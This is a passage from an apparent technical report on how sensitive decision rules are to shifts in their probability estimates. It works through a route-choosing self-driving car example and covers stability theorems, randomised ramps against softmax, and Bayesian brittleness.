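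Discounting restores continuity, but there is still no Lipschitz constant, just as there was none for the car that took Route A with probability √p. With β = 0.9, an initial error of a thousandth of a metre leads to a total discounted loss of about 3.9, out of a possible 10. The total is about 1.4 for an error of a millionth of a metre and about 0.5 for a billionth.

### Stable and unstable decision problems

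Kadane and Chuang let both the decision-maker's opinion and the truth vary, using two sequences of distributions that converge weakly to the same limit H. The decision-maker believes a distribution from one sequence, while the true distribution is the corresponding member of the other. The decision-maker may take any decision whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum under the believed distribution. Its excess loss is the amount by which its expected loss under the true distribution exceeds the minimum possible. The problem is strongly stable if the excess loss vanishes for every such decision as the distributions converge and ε then shrinks to 0. If it vanishes for only some particular choice of decisions, the problem is weakly stable, and they call that choice the stabilizing decision.

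Errors in the stated loss function make no difference in the limit if they shrink uniformly to zero. If every stated loss is within η of the true loss, every expected loss is also within η of its true value. A decision that is nearly optimal under the stated losses is therefore nearly optimal under the true ones when η is small.

One of the paper's examples, which has two decisions and a threshold, fits the car well. Suppose Route B is dangerous only if the pedestrian stands past the kerb line. The car believes the pedestrian is well behind the line with probability 0.80, exactly on it with probability 0.15 and well past it with probability 0.05. Standing on the line counts as off the road, so p = 0.05 and the car takes Route B. But if a pedestrian believed to be on the line is in fact a millimetre past it, the true p is 0.20. Route B then has an expected loss of 2, and the excess loss is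 1. Any smaller distance past the line gives the same result, so the problem is unstable. The total variation distance between the believed and true distributions is 0.15, and the excess loss stays within the corresponding bound of 1.5.

If the probabilities are instead 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the two routes tie and the problem is weakly stable. A small displacement can move a pedestrian from the line into the road, but it cannot move one who was well past the line back out of the road. The true p can therefore be higher than believed but not noticeably lower, so Route A is the stabilizing decision.

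Instability of this kind requires a loss that jumps. Kadane and Chuang prove that a problem is strongly stable for every opinion H if the loss is bounded and continuous in the state, uniformly over decisions. "Uniformly" means that for each state and each ε, a single δ works for all decisions. They first set aside the far tails, which add little to the expected loss because their probability is small and the loss is bounded. They then divide the rest into finitely many pieces, each so small that no decision's loss varies much within it. Each expected loss is then close to a weighted sum of the probabilities of the pieces, and those probabilities converge. Because the same pieces work for all decisions, all the expected losses converge together, so a decision that is nearly best under one distribution is nearly best under the other.

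### Squared error and far-away outliers

Squared error on the whole number line is unbounded, and there is no point where it meets the continuity condition uniformly over all guesses. Kadane and Chuang show that it is unstable for every opinion with a finite variance. The best guess under squared error is the mean. Moving a share 1/n of the probability to the number n raises the mean by about 1, because the share times the distance is about 1. The excess loss from keeping the old guess is the square of the change in the mean, so it stays near 1 even as n grows and the share moved shrinks.

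Gibbs and Su use the same kind of shift, starting from a distribution with all its probability at 0, to show that two distances can behave differently. As n grows, the Prokhorov distance falls to 0, but the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. Squared error passes under Wasserstein distance because the means of two distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between them, so the excess loss is at most the square of that distance. Whether squared error passes therefore depends on the choice of distance.

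Kadane and Chuang's fix is to restrict states and guesses to a bounded, closed set. Squared error then meets the conditions of their theorem and is strongly stable, but this guarantees only that some δ exists. On the interval from 0 to 10,000, the outlier shift moves the mean from 0 to 100 and causes an excess loss of 10,000. Keeping the excess below 1 would require a total variation distance below 0.0001.

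Absolute error is strongly stable even on the whole line, provided that the expected loss is finite. Absolute error grows without limit, but the excess-loss bound depends on the difference between the losses of two guesses, and this difference is never larger than the gap between the guesses. In the outlier shift, the best guess, which for absolute error is the median, remains 0. The expected error rises from 0 to 100, but no other guess would make it lower.

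Slow growth in the loss does not by itself guarantee that a small shift causes a small excess loss. In another of their examples, the loss from an underestimate equals its size, while the loss from an overestimate never exceeds 1. Suppose the number being estimated is almost certainly 0 but has a probability of 1/n of being 2n. The expected loss is 2 for a guess of 0 and less than 1 for a guess of 2n. Someone who ignores the small probability guesses 0 and therefore has an excess loss of more than 1 for every n.

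### When the best action converges too

*Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca, 2023) distinguishes continuity of the value from convergence of the choice. An act assigns an outcome to every state of the world, and a menu is the set of available acts. A preference is robust if the menu's value converges whenever the distributions converge weakly. It is strongly robust if every sequence of increasingly near-optimal acts also converges to an optimal act.

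Stanca proves that strong robustness implies robustness when acts are bounded. Because of this restriction, the result does not conflict with the earlier guessing example, in which the best guess stayed at 0 while the value jumped.

A compact menu is always robust. Compactness implies that, for any tolerance, there is a finite selection of acts such that every act on the menu is within that tolerance of a selected one. Under weak convergence, the expected utility of each selected act converges, so the value of the selection does too. The rest of the menu can add only an amount that shrinks with the tolerance. If the menu also has only one optimal act, the preference is strongly robust.

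The car has only two acts to choose from, so its menu is compact. The value is continuous at every p, and the choice converges at every p except 0.1. At p = 0.1, near-optimal choices can alternate between the two routes forever.

An observer cannot easily change what people believe, so Stanca also characterises robustness through choices alone. This approach keeps the belief fixed and replaces the acts' outcomes in some event, so that each act has the expected utility it would have had under the changed belief. A preference is robust exactly when choices from these altered menus can converge to an optimal act from the original menu.

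Stanca compares degrees of robustness by taking a set of plausible alternatives to P and asking how fast the value changes when a small share of an alternative Q is mixed into P. If the optimal act is unique and the preference is robust, the initial rate of change is the expected utility of that act under Q minus its expected utility under P. Any change in the choice itself has no effect on this initial rate. The measure m is the largest such difference over the set, so a lower m means greater robustness.

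The definition equates m with the largest change in either direction, but the two can differ. Suppose the car's estimate of p is 0.05, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.12. It takes Route B, whose expected utility is −0.5. At best the expected utility could be −0.2, so m is 0.3. At worst it could be −1.2, a fall of 0.7, which is the figure an operator worried about harm would want.

Stanca applies the measure to an investor who divides their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. The investor models the risky returns with either a normal distribution or a Student's t-distribution, which makes extreme returns more likely. Their utility function penalises extreme outcomes heavily, and the optimal value is about 0.1637 under both models. The set of alternatives contains all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the normal one. For the largest of three such sets,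 Stanca reports 0.1918 for the normal model and 0.1905 for the t-distribution. These figures include the optimal value, which the formula subtracts, so m is about 0.028 for the normal model and 0.027 for the t-distribution. The t-distribution therefore counts as slightly more robust, mainly because the investor who uses it puts 11.8% of their wealth in the risky asset instead of 12.1%.

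## Why the best action jumps and what randomising costs

The car's excess loss passes the robustness criterion, but its choice of route does not, because the best route changes from B to A at p = 0.1. Any rule that selects one action from a finite list is discontinuous somewhere, unless it selects the same action under every distribution. To get continuity, a designer has to let the system either choose from a continuous range of actions, such as speeds, or choose probabilities and draw the route at random. Drawing at random raises the expected loss by an amount we can calculate for the car.

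### Why a finite list of actions forces a jump

To measure how much a decision changes, we need a distance between actions. If any two different actions are 1 apart, the criterion allows no change of action for any ε below 1.

Suppose a rule selects Route B under a distribution P and Route A under another distribution Q. The rule also selects an action under the equal mixture of P and Q, and this action must differ from the one under P or the one under Q. In total variation, the mixture is half as far from either distribution as P and Q are from each other, so the rule still selects different actions for two distributions that are half as far apart.

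After twenty halvings, the two distributions are less than a millionth apart. If the halving continues forever, the pairs converge to a single distribution P*. The rule selects one action at P*, but it selects a different action for at least one member of every pair. Since these pairs get arbitrarily close to P*, the rule is discontinuous there.

For the car's optimal rule, the search starts with p = 0 and p = 1. It narrows to the interval from 0 to 0.125 after three steps and from 0.0625 to 0.125 after four, and it converges to 0.1. The proof works for any number of contexts and any finite number of actions, whether the rule is a formula, a table or a neural network.

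The proof requires that the rule accept every mixture of P and Q. The set of all distributions is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces, because one can mix any two distributions in any proportion. If the car's estimate of p were always either at most 0.05 or at least 0.2, the optimal rule would be continuous, with δ = 0.15 for every ε, because no smaller shift could cross the gap.

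### Optimality against robustness

A car that always minimises expected loss can choose freely between the routes only at p = 0.1, where their expected losses are equal, and no choice at that point removes the jump. If the car tosses a coin there, its probability of taking Route A is 0 when p is just below 0.1, 0.5 at 0.1 and 1 just above.

Decision optimality and robustness, two of the five desired theorems of Upreti and colleagues, therefore conflict when the system selects a single action. A continuous rule always selects the same action, whatever the distribution. If that action is optimal under every distribution, it is optimal when any one context is certain, so no other action has a lower loss in any context. The two properties are compatible only in this case, where the system can choose the action without using probabilities.

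In their discussion of optimality, Upreti and colleagues require a continuous and bounded utility function, partly to avoid abrupt changes in utility. The decision can still change abruptly. Each route's expected loss is a continuous function of p, but the decision jumps from one route to the other where the two lines cross.

### Buridan's Principle

A problem named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan has a similar structure. A donkey halfway between two bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Lamport (2012) turns the story into a proof about physical mechanisms. One bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the donkey starts at x. Lamport assumes that physical systems respond continuously to their starting conditions, so the donkey's position after t seconds is a continuous function of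 x. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. By continuity, for any t, however large, there is a range of starting points from which the donkey has reached neither bale after t seconds.

In general, no mechanism can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input with a continuous range of values. The earlier proof showed that a rule that always returns an action jumps. Lamport assumes instead that the mechanism cannot jump, and concludes that it sometimes fails to return an action in time.

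Suppose a circuit in the car compares a voltage representing p with a fixed threshold and has a tenth of a second to set the steering. Low voltages lead to Route B and high voltages to Route A. For a narrow range of voltages near the threshold, the steering is still between the two settings when the time is up. Lamport describes a similar danger at a level crossing without a gate, where a driver has to cross or wait before a train arrives, and some arrival times leave the car on the track.

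Computer engineers know this as the arbiter problem. It arises when a processor checks for a signal from an outside device just as the signal is changing. The circuit can then produce a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which some parts of the machine treat as 0 and others as 1. Lamport suspects that some computers failed once or twice a week before designers recognised the problem. Designers usually allow more time, because the probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially. If it halved every nanosecond, for example, 50 extra nanoseconds would reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

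Lamport rejects two popular solutions. The first is to add a special action, such as stopping the car, for cases that are too close to call. The driver then has to decide whether a case is too close to call, which is another discrete decision with a continuous input. In this report's terms, stopping is a third action, and the rule now has a jump on each side of it. The second is to rely on random vibrations to push the mechanism off the point of indecision. Vibrations can make it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose, but they are as likely to push the mechanism towards that point as away from it.

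Extra actions can still make indecision less dangerous. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can slow down continuously as the choice between left and right gets closer to a tie, and stop in front of the tree if necessary. The driver might take a long time to choose but will not crash.

Ordinary digital computation avoids the problem because the voltage of each bit in memory lies in one of two ranges with a gap between them, like the gap in the car's restricted estimates. The computer does not read a bit while its voltage is changing. The problem returns when the computer converts a continuous signal, such as video from a camera, into digits. Lamport also notes that no experiment of finite precision can prove that a mechanism is continuous or that its decision time has no limit. In practice, the principle means that a decision may occasionally take much longer than expected.

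### Berge's theorem and the set of best actions

The selected action jumps at a tie, but the set of all best actions, S(P), changes in a more orderly way. In the car example, S(P) contains only Route B when p is below 0.1, both routes when p equals 0.1, and only Route A when p is above 0.1.

The set of best actions can be continuous in two senses. When the set is compact, it is upper hemicontinuous at P if, for every ε, there is a δ such that every best action under any distribution within δ of P is within ε of some best action under P. It is lower hemicontinuous at P if, for every ε, there is a δ such that every best action under P is within ε of some best action under each distribution within δ of P.

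The car's set of best actions is upper hemicontinuous at p = 0.1 because any action that is best at a nearby p is also best at 0.1. It is not lower hemicontinuous there because Route A is a best action at 0.1 but not at 0.0999. With a finite list of actions, a small enough shift can remove actions from the set of best ones but cannot add any.

Berge's maximum theorem, which the French mathematician Claude Berge published in 1959, shows that this is a general pattern. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, gives a version with proof, using the term "semicontinuous" instead of "hemicontinuous". If the available actions do not depend on P, it has two conditions:

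- The expected loss L(a, P) is continuous in the action and the distribution together.
- The set of available actions is compact, which for actions described by numbers means that it is bounded and includes its edges.

The optimal value V(P) is then continuous, and S(P) is upper hemicontinuous.

To prove the claim about S(P), suppose it is false. Then there are distributions P₁, P₂, … that converge to P, each with a best action aₙ that is at least ε away from every best action under P. Because the set of actions is compact, a subsequence of the aₙ converges to an available action a. Along this subsequence, L(aₙ, Pₙ) converges to L(a, P) because the loss is continuous. But L(aₙ, Pₙ) is also the optimal value V(Pₙ), which converges to V(P). So L(a, P) = V(P), and a is therefore a best action under P. This contradicts the assumption that every aₙ is at least ε away from every best action under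 P, because the subsequence converges to a.

If there is only one best action under P, upper hemicontinuity amounts to ordinary continuity at P, so a jump requires a tie.

These conditions fail in an example from Stanca, a variant of the earlier squared-error problem in which a share 1/n of the probability moves to the number n² instead of n. The best guess then rises by about n, so it goes to infinity as the total variation distance shrinks to 0. The set of guesses is not compact, and the expected loss is not continuous in the distribution. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) extends the theorem to action sets that are not compact, but that would not help here because the expected loss is still discontinuous. *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping* (2026) studies the related case in which the objective and the set of available actions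 are themselves approximations.

A continuous optimal value protects only the people whose losses are in the table. Suppose the residents along Route A have a loss of 1 whenever a car passes, and the designer left this out. Their expected loss jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 0.1, although the car's optimal value does not jump. Salas studies problems of this type, in which a leader makes a choice, a follower responds with a best action, and the leader's loss depends on that response. When several of the follower's actions tie for best, the leader's loss is undefined until someone specifies how the follower chooses among them. The leader has a best choice under fairly general conditions if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, but may have none if the follower breaks them against the leader, because the leader's loss may approach a lower limit without reaching it.

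### How far a distribution can shift before the choice changes

Away from ties, a deterministic choice is completely stable against small shifts. Let a be the best action under P and b another action, and let g(c) be the loss of b minus the loss of a in context c. The average of g under P is the margin of a over b. Let R be the range of g. If P shifts to P′, the average of g falls by at most R × TV(P, P′), so a is still better than b as long as

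TV(P, P′) < margin / R.

At p = 0.15, Route A has an expected loss of 1 and Route B has 1.5, so the margin is 0.5. The difference between their losses has a range of 10, as before, so the choice is safe for shifts smaller than 0.5/10 = 0.05. That bound is exactly the distance from p = 0.15 to the tie at p = 0.1.

If there are more than two actions, one has to calculate this ratio for every alternative and take the smallest, which does not always belong to the second-best action. An alternative with a margin of 0.5 and a range of 1 cannot overtake the best action unless the shift is at least 0.5, but a shift of just over 0.02 may be enough for an alternative with a margin of 2 and a range of 100.

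Rare but severe contexts can make the safe radius much smaller. Suppose Route B has a loss of 10 with one pedestrian and 100 with several, and the probabilities are 0.995 for a clear road, 0.004 for one pedestrian and 0.001 for several. Route B's expected loss is 0.14, so its margin over Route A is 0.86. The range is 100, so the safe radius is only 0.0086. With just the two original contexts and p = 0.005, the safe radius would be 0.095.

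Stanca traces a similar approach to work by Fishburn and colleagues in the 1960s, who asked how much a probability would have to change before the optimal action changed. An operator can use the radius to check individual decisions. If the operator expects shifts of less than 0.02, the car's choice will not change when p is at most 0.08 or at least 0.12. Between those values the choice may change, but by the bound derived earlier, the excess loss from keeping the old route would be less than 0.2.

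### Actions from a continuous range

A car that chooses a speed has a continuous range of actions. The best speed can then move smoothly with p, provided the loss has the right shape. Three conditions are enough:

- The set of available actions is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its edges and every point between any two of its members.
- In each context, the loss is strongly convex in the action. For a single number such as speed, this means that the slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit of increase in the action, for some γ above 0.
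- For any fixed action, this slope changes by at most β for each unit of distance between contexts.

If a is the best action under P and a′ is the best under P′, then

|a − a′| ≤ (β/γ) × W(P, P′),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) states this bound and attributes it to Perdomo and colleagues.

To derive the bound when the action is a single number, suppose a′ is greater than a. The slope of the expected loss under P cannot be negative at a, or a slightly larger action would be better. By strong convexity, the slope under P is therefore at least γ(a′ − a) at a′. The slope under P′ cannot be positive at a′, or a slightly smaller action would be better. The two slopes at a′ therefore differ by at least γ(a′ − a). Each slope is an average over contexts of a quantity that changes by at most β per unit of distance, so they differ by at most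 β × W(P, P′). Dividing by γ gives the bound. For actions with several components, the same proof works with slopes in the direction from a to a′.

A similar bound holds for total variation. If the slope at any fixed action varies by at most r across contexts, the best action moves by at most (r/γ) × TV(P, P′).

Suppose the ideal speed is 10 metres per second on a clear road and 2 when there is a pedestrian, and the loss is the squared difference from the ideal. The best speed is then 10 − 8p. If p rises from 0.09 to 0.11, the car slows from 9.28 to 9.12 metres per second. Since γ is 2 and r is 16, the bound is 8 times the shift in p, which equals the actual change in speed. If errors count ten times as much when there is a pedestrian, r rises to 160 and the bound to 80 times the shift. Higher stakes make the best speed more sensitive to p, but it still does not jump.

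*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies decisions that change the distribution they depend on. For instance, more people may cross a street once cars slow down. If a change in the action shifts the distribution by at most s times the size of that change, the bound implies that the next change in the best action is at most sβ/γ times the previous one. When this factor is below 1, repeated adjustments get smaller and the action converges to a stable point.

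Without strong convexity, the best action can be much more sensitive to changes in p. Suppose the expected loss of an action a is a⁴/4 − (p − 0.1)a. The best action is the cube root of p − 0.1, which is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.101, the best action moves from 0 to 0.1, a hundred times the shift in p. The slope of a⁴/4 hardly changes near 0, so no γ above 0 satisfies the strong convexity condition.

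If the loss is not convex, the best action can jump even though the available actions form a continuous range, and a jump can be safer than a continuous response. The driver approaching Lamport's tree can turn the wheel by any angle, but passing on either side is good and everything in between is bad. If the driver cannot stop and steers by a rule that depends continuously on the starting position, they will hit the tree from some positions. Lamport proves the same for an aeroplane approaching a balloon, even though the aeroplane can also climb or dive. If it passes on the correct side when it starts far enough to the left, right, top or bottom, continuity implies that it hits the balloon from some starting point in between.

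### The lowest cost of a continuous random choice

The car can also choose from a continuous range of outputs by setting the probability q(p) of taking Route A. The expected loss is then q + (1 − q) × 10p, which equals 10p − (10p − 1)q. This is a straight line in q, so it is not strongly convex, and the best q is still 0 when p is below 0.1 and 1 when p is above 0.1.

The operator can avoid the jump by accepting a small excess loss h. When p is below 0.1, the excess loss is q × (1 − 10p), so q can be at most the smaller of h/(1 − 10p) and 1. When p is above 0.1, the excess loss is (1 − q) × (10p − 1), so q must be at least the larger of 1 − h/(10p − 1) and 0. Salas works through the same problem in different notation and shows that these bounds are continuous. For h = 0.0625, q can be at most 0.25 at p = 0.075 and must be at least 0.75 at p = 0.125. Any continuous curve that stays within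 the bounds gives a continuous rule with an excess loss of at most h.

A smaller h narrows the band near the tie, so the curve must be steeper. To find how steep, suppose q has Lipschitz constant L. At the tie, q(0.1) is either at least 0.5 or at most 0.5.

Take the case where it is at least 0.5. At a distance d below the tie, q is at least 0.5 − Ld, and Route A is worse than Route B by 10d. The excess loss there is therefore at least

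10d × (0.5 − Ld).

This is largest at d = 1/(4L), where it equals 10 × 1/(4L) × 0.25 = 0.625/L. If q(0.1) is at most 0.5, the same calculation applies to the probability of Route B at distance d above the tie. Any rule with Lipschitz constant L therefore has a worst-case excess loss of at least 0.625/L.

The calculation requires L to be at least 2.5, because for smaller L the point 1/(4L) below the tie would be a negative probability. The bound can then fail. With L = 0, for example, a car that takes Route A with probability 0.9 for every p has an excess loss of at most 0.9.

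A linear ramp centred on the tie attains the bound. The car takes Route A with probability 0.5 + L(p − 0.1), cut off at 0 and 1. At a distance d from the tie, the excess loss is 10d × (0.5 − Ld) until the probability reaches 0 or 1, so the maximum is 0.625/L. With L = 10, the car always takes Route B when p is at most 0.05, always takes Route A when p is at least 0.15, and randomises in between. The worst excess loss is 0.0625, at p = 0.075 and p = 0.125.

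The ramp has to be centred on the tie to minimise the worst-case excess loss. The steep rule from earlier, which rises from 0 at p = 0.1 to 1 at p = 0.1001, has a worst-case excess loss of 2.5/L, four times the minimum. A ramp that reaches 1 at p = 0.1 has the same worst-case excess loss if L is at least 5, but its errors are all on the side of caution, since it never takes Route B when p is above 0.1. An operator may prefer this ramp to the centred one despite the larger loss.

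The minimum excess loss also rises with the stakes. It is R/(16L), where R is the range of the difference between the two routes' losses, provided L is large enough for the position of the tie. If hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000, R is 1,000 and the minimum is 62.5/L. To keep the excess loss at 0.0625, the car needs L = 1,000 instead of 10, so δ has to be a hundred times smaller for the same ε.

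### Softmax and longer lists of actions

The most common way to turn losses into probabilities is the softmax rule. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−λ × expected loss), where a larger λ favours the best action more strongly. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed it as a model of choice in 1959, and it is now a standard final step in neural networks that classify. With two actions it becomes the logistic function:

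q(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10p − 1))).

The slope of this function is greatest at the tie, where it is 2.5λ, so setting λ = 0.4L gives the function a Lipschitz constant of L. At a distance d from the tie, the excess loss is 10d/(1 + exp(4Ld)), which equals (2.5/L) × u/(1 + eᵘ) with u = 4Ld. Since u/(1 + eᵘ) has a maximum of about 0.278, at u ≈ 1.28, the worst-case excess loss is about 0.696/L, which is 11% more than for the ramp.

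| Lipschitz constant L | A δ that works for ε = 0.01 | Worst excess loss with the ramp | Worst excess loss with softmax | Values of p at which the ramp randomises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.278 | 0 to 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0625 | 0.0696 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00625 | 0.00696 | 0.095 to 0.105 |

The two rules differ more away from the tie. With L = 10 and p = 0.2, the ramp always takes Route A, but softmax takes Route B on 1.8% of trips, although Route B's expected loss is twice Route A's. If L = 100 and every value of p is equally common, the average excess loss is about 0.00004 for the ramp and 0.0001 for softmax.

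*Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) studies this trade-off for any number of actions. It considers two requirements for a rule. The weaker one limits the rule's expected shortfall from the best action, and the stronger one limits the shortfall of every action the rule might select. Softmax can meet only the weaker requirement, because it gives every action some probability. The paper constructs a piecewise linear rule that meets the stronger one, and with two actions this rule is the ramp. For the car, a ramp with slope L never takes a route whose expected loss exceeds the best route's by more than 5/L.

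With more actions, softmax has to be steeper to keep the expected shortfall the same, because many slightly worse actions can together take a large share of the probability. The value of λ that Epasto and colleagues use to guarantee a given shortfall is proportional to the logarithm of the number of actions, so it is about ten times as large for 1,000 actions as for two.

Their piecewise linear rule avoids this factor if one measures the change in input by, for example, the sum of the changes in all the actions' values. They prove that no rule can avoid it if one instead measures the change in input by the largest change in any value and the change in output by total variation. Measuring by the largest change suits a shift in the context distribution, which can change the expected losses of all actions at once. For such shifts, the piecewise linear rule's main advantage is that it never selects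 a clearly inferior action.

The ranking also depends on how one measures the change in output. At p = 0.05, the ramp with L = 10 never takes Route A, but at p = 0.051 it takes it with probability 0.01. The total variation distance between these outputs is 0.01, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the second to the first is infinite. Epasto and colleagues prove that no rule with a Lipschitz constant for this kind of divergence can exclude all clearly inferior actions. Under that measure, softmax is the best rule up to a constant factor.

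### When randomising is acceptable

A continuous q(p) makes the probabilities stable, but the route can still differ from one trip to the next. At p = 0.1, two cars with the same software and the same estimate take different routes half the time, whereas under a deterministic rule they would always take the same route.

The car can implement the ramp by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and taking Route A if the number is below q(p). With L = 10, a draw of 0.3 sends the car down Route A whenever p is above 0.08. The draw therefore sets a random threshold between 0.05 and 0.15, and the car's rule jumps at that threshold. If the manufacturer made one draw per car and stored it, every car would have a discontinuous rule, but the share of the fleet on each route would change continuously with p. Comparing the draw with q(p) is also a discrete decision with a continuous input, so Buridan's Principle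 still applies to the hardware.

Whether this is good enough depends on why the operator wants continuity. A city that wants to avoid sudden changes in traffic cares about the share of cars on each route, which the ramp controls. The ramp doesn't help a pedestrian who needs to predict what a particular car will do, and a fixed, published threshold would be more useful.

Upreti and colleagues reserve random selection for situations in which several actions are ethically acceptable, and they want each action's probability to be proportionate to its ethical relevance. These two requirements can conflict, because a rule that gives every action a probability in proportion to a score may also select unacceptable ones. The ramp can meet the first requirement if the operator first decides how much worse than the best an acceptable action may be. If the limit is an expected loss of 0.5 above the best,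 5/L can be at most 0.5, so L must be at least 10. With a limit of 0.05, L must be at least 100, so the car randomises only when p is between 0.095 and 0.105. The limit applies to the expected loss, so a car that takes Route B can still hit someone.

The car should also draw only one random number per manoeuvre. If it drew ten times while approaching the junction, with q = 0.5 each time, it would switch actions 4.5 times on average. Lamport describes a driver at a level crossing who hesitates in much the same way, switching between brake and accelerator. The car should store the number it drew so that investigators can reproduce the decision after an accident.

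Random choice also conflicts with convergence, another of the five desired theorems, if that theorem covers decisions computed from the distribution. A car that keeps using the ramp takes each route half the time at p = 0.1, however much experience it has, so it never settles on one. If the system converges at every p, its behaviour approaches a deterministic rule, which must either jump somewhere or always select the same route. If the rule jumps, the Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as the system learns, so any δ that works early on for a small ε eventually becomes too large.

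## Decisions that depend on an observed context

So far the car has either seen Route B clearly or known nothing but the probability p. Most systems fall between these cases. They observe something related to what matters, update their probabilities and then act. Suppose the car has a camera that gives a reading on every trip. The context is now the reading, which the car observes, and the outcome is whether a pedestrian is on Route B, which it does not observe. The input is a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every pair of reading and outcome. From this the car computes the posterior:

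P(pedestrian | reading) = P(reading and pedestrian) / P(reading).

The car then uses the posterior to choose a route, just as it used p. The new step is dividing by the probability of the reading, which magnifies errors when the reading is rare.

Suppose a blurred shape appears at the kerb with probability 0.001. This total includes 0.0004 for the harmful case, where a pedestrian is on the route, and 0.0006 for the safe case, where there is none. Given the shape, the posterior probability of a pedestrian is 0.4. If 0.0002 of the probability moves from the safe case to the harmful one, the posterior rises to 0.0006/0.001 = 0.6. The joint distribution has shifted by 0.0002 in total variation and the posterior by 0.2, a thousand times as much. If the shape had a probability of 0.5, the same shift would change the posterior by only 0.0004.

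### A bound on the change in the posterior

Bayes' rule describes the same step in terms of a prior, which is the distribution over outcomes before the observation, and a likelihood for each outcome, which is the probability of the observation given that outcome. Let Z be the average likelihood under the prior, which equals the probability of the observation. Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that if the prior shifts and the likelihoods stay the same, then

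TV(posterior, posterior′) ≤ (2/Z) × TV(prior, prior′).

The bound also covers shifts in the joint distribution if Z is taken to be the probability of the observed context. For the blurred shape, the bound on the change is 2,000 × 0.0002 = 0.4, twice the actual change.

A slightly different proof removes the factor of 2. Let q and q′ be the posterior probabilities of a pedestrian under the joint distributions P and P′. Define a function g that is 1 − q′ if the reading occurs with a pedestrian, −q′ if it occurs without one, and 0 if it does not occur. The average of g is Z × (q − q′) under P and 0 under P′. The range of g is 1, so by the bound for expected losses these averages differ by at most TV(P, P′). Therefore

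|q − q′| ≤ TV(P, P′)/Z.

The blurred shape attains this bound.

The constant is "local" because it depends on the starting distribution. The posterior is continuous wherever Z is above 0, but Z can be arbitrarily small, so no single δ works for all starting distributions. The Heine–Cantor argument does not apply here because the posterior is undefined where Z = 0.

The rarity of an observation does not by itself magnify an error in the prior. Multiplying all likelihoods by the same number leaves the posterior unchanged, so we can scale them so that the largest is 1. Suppose the camera goes blank on one trip in 1,000, whether or not there is a pedestrian. After scaling, Z is 1, and the posterior equals the prior. The scaled Z is small only when the observation is much less likely under the outcomes that hold most of the prior probability than under the outcome that fits it best. Rarity can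 magnify an error in the joint distribution, because that error can include a mistake about how often the camera goes blank when there is a pedestrian.

Sprungk proves similar bounds for other measures of the shift. In the table, Z′ is the average likelihood after the shift, and the likelihoods are at most 1.

| Measure | Largest change in the posterior, by the same measure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
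| Total variation | (2/Z) × TV | none |
| Kullback–Leibler | the sum of the divergences in both directions, divided by the smaller of Z and Z′ | both priors rule out the same events |
| Wasserstein | (1 + DM)² × W, divided by the square of the smaller of Z and Z′ | outcomes are at most D apart; the likelihood has Lipschitz constant M |

The Wasserstein bound has the strictest conditions. If the likelihood is discontinuous, moving an outcome a tiny distance can make a likely observation impossible.

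More data can weaken these bounds, because a longer series of observations is less probable. This is compatible with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which the posterior settles on the truth whatever the prior, under suitable conditions. One of those conditions is that the prior gives some probability to the neighbourhood of the truth, and a small shift can remove that probability.

### One context or all of them

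A rare context contributes little to the average loss over all trips. Suppose the car's joint distribution gives the blurred shape a probability of 0.00005 with a pedestrian and 0.00095 without one. The posterior probability of a pedestrian is then 0.05, so the car takes Route B. If the true joint probabilities are 0.00025 and 0.00075, the posterior should be 0.25, and Route B has an expected loss of 2.5 against 1 for Route A. The excess loss is 1.5 on a trip with this reading, but only 0.0015 on average over all trips.

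The average excess loss is small because the earlier bound applies to the whole rule that maps readings to routes, treated as a single action. The difference in loss between the car's rule and the best rule has a range of 10, and the shift is 0.0002, so the average excess loss is at most 0.002. Dividing by Z increases the posterior error, but the reading occurs only with probability Z.

An operator therefore has to decide which loss the criterion covers. *Conditional Risk Minimization with Side Information* (2025) distinguishes methods that minimise the loss given an observed context from methods that choose a decision rule for its average loss under the joint distribution. If losses are bounded and the shift is measured in total variation, a single δ works for the average loss. For the loss in each context, δ shrinks in proportion to Z. An operator who reports only the average can miss serious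 errors in rare contexts.

### Bayesian brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues begin with a case in which Bayes' rule is robust. A bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the others are fair. Someone draws a coin and tosses ten heads in a row, so the probability that it is the unfair coin is about 0.91. If the "fair" coins actually land heads 49% of the time, the correct probability is 0.925. A person who believes that those coins are exactly fair and that the bag holds only 100 coins gets 0.912, which is close to the correct value.

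Their brittleness theorem concerns data that can take a continuous range of values, such as a voltage. It starts from a family of models, each a possible distribution of the data, and a prior over them. The aim is to estimate some quantity, such as the mean of the true distribution, from n data points, each observed to within a distance r. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem requires only that the largest probability any model gives to any interval of radius r shrinks to 0 as r does. Most models of continuous data satisfy this condition.

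Suppose instead that every model can shift by less than α in total variation or Prokhorov distance. For any α above 0, if the resolution is fine enough, some permitted shift moves the posterior estimate arbitrarily close to the highest value that the quantity had under the original prior, or beyond it. Another permitted shift does the same for the lowest value. This holds for any number of data points and any observed values.

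Suppose the car's sensor gives a number with four decimals, and all 10,000 possible numbers are equally likely whether or not there is a pedestrian. The posterior probability of a pedestrian then equals the prior, say 0.05, whatever the sensor reads. Now suppose it reads 0.5000, and the model for an empty road is changed so that this number never occurs and its probability is spread over the other numbers. The model has shifted by only 0.0001, but the posterior probability of a pedestrian is now 1. The same change to the model for a road with a pedestrian instead would make it 0. If the sensor gave five decimals, a shift of 0.00001 would be enough.

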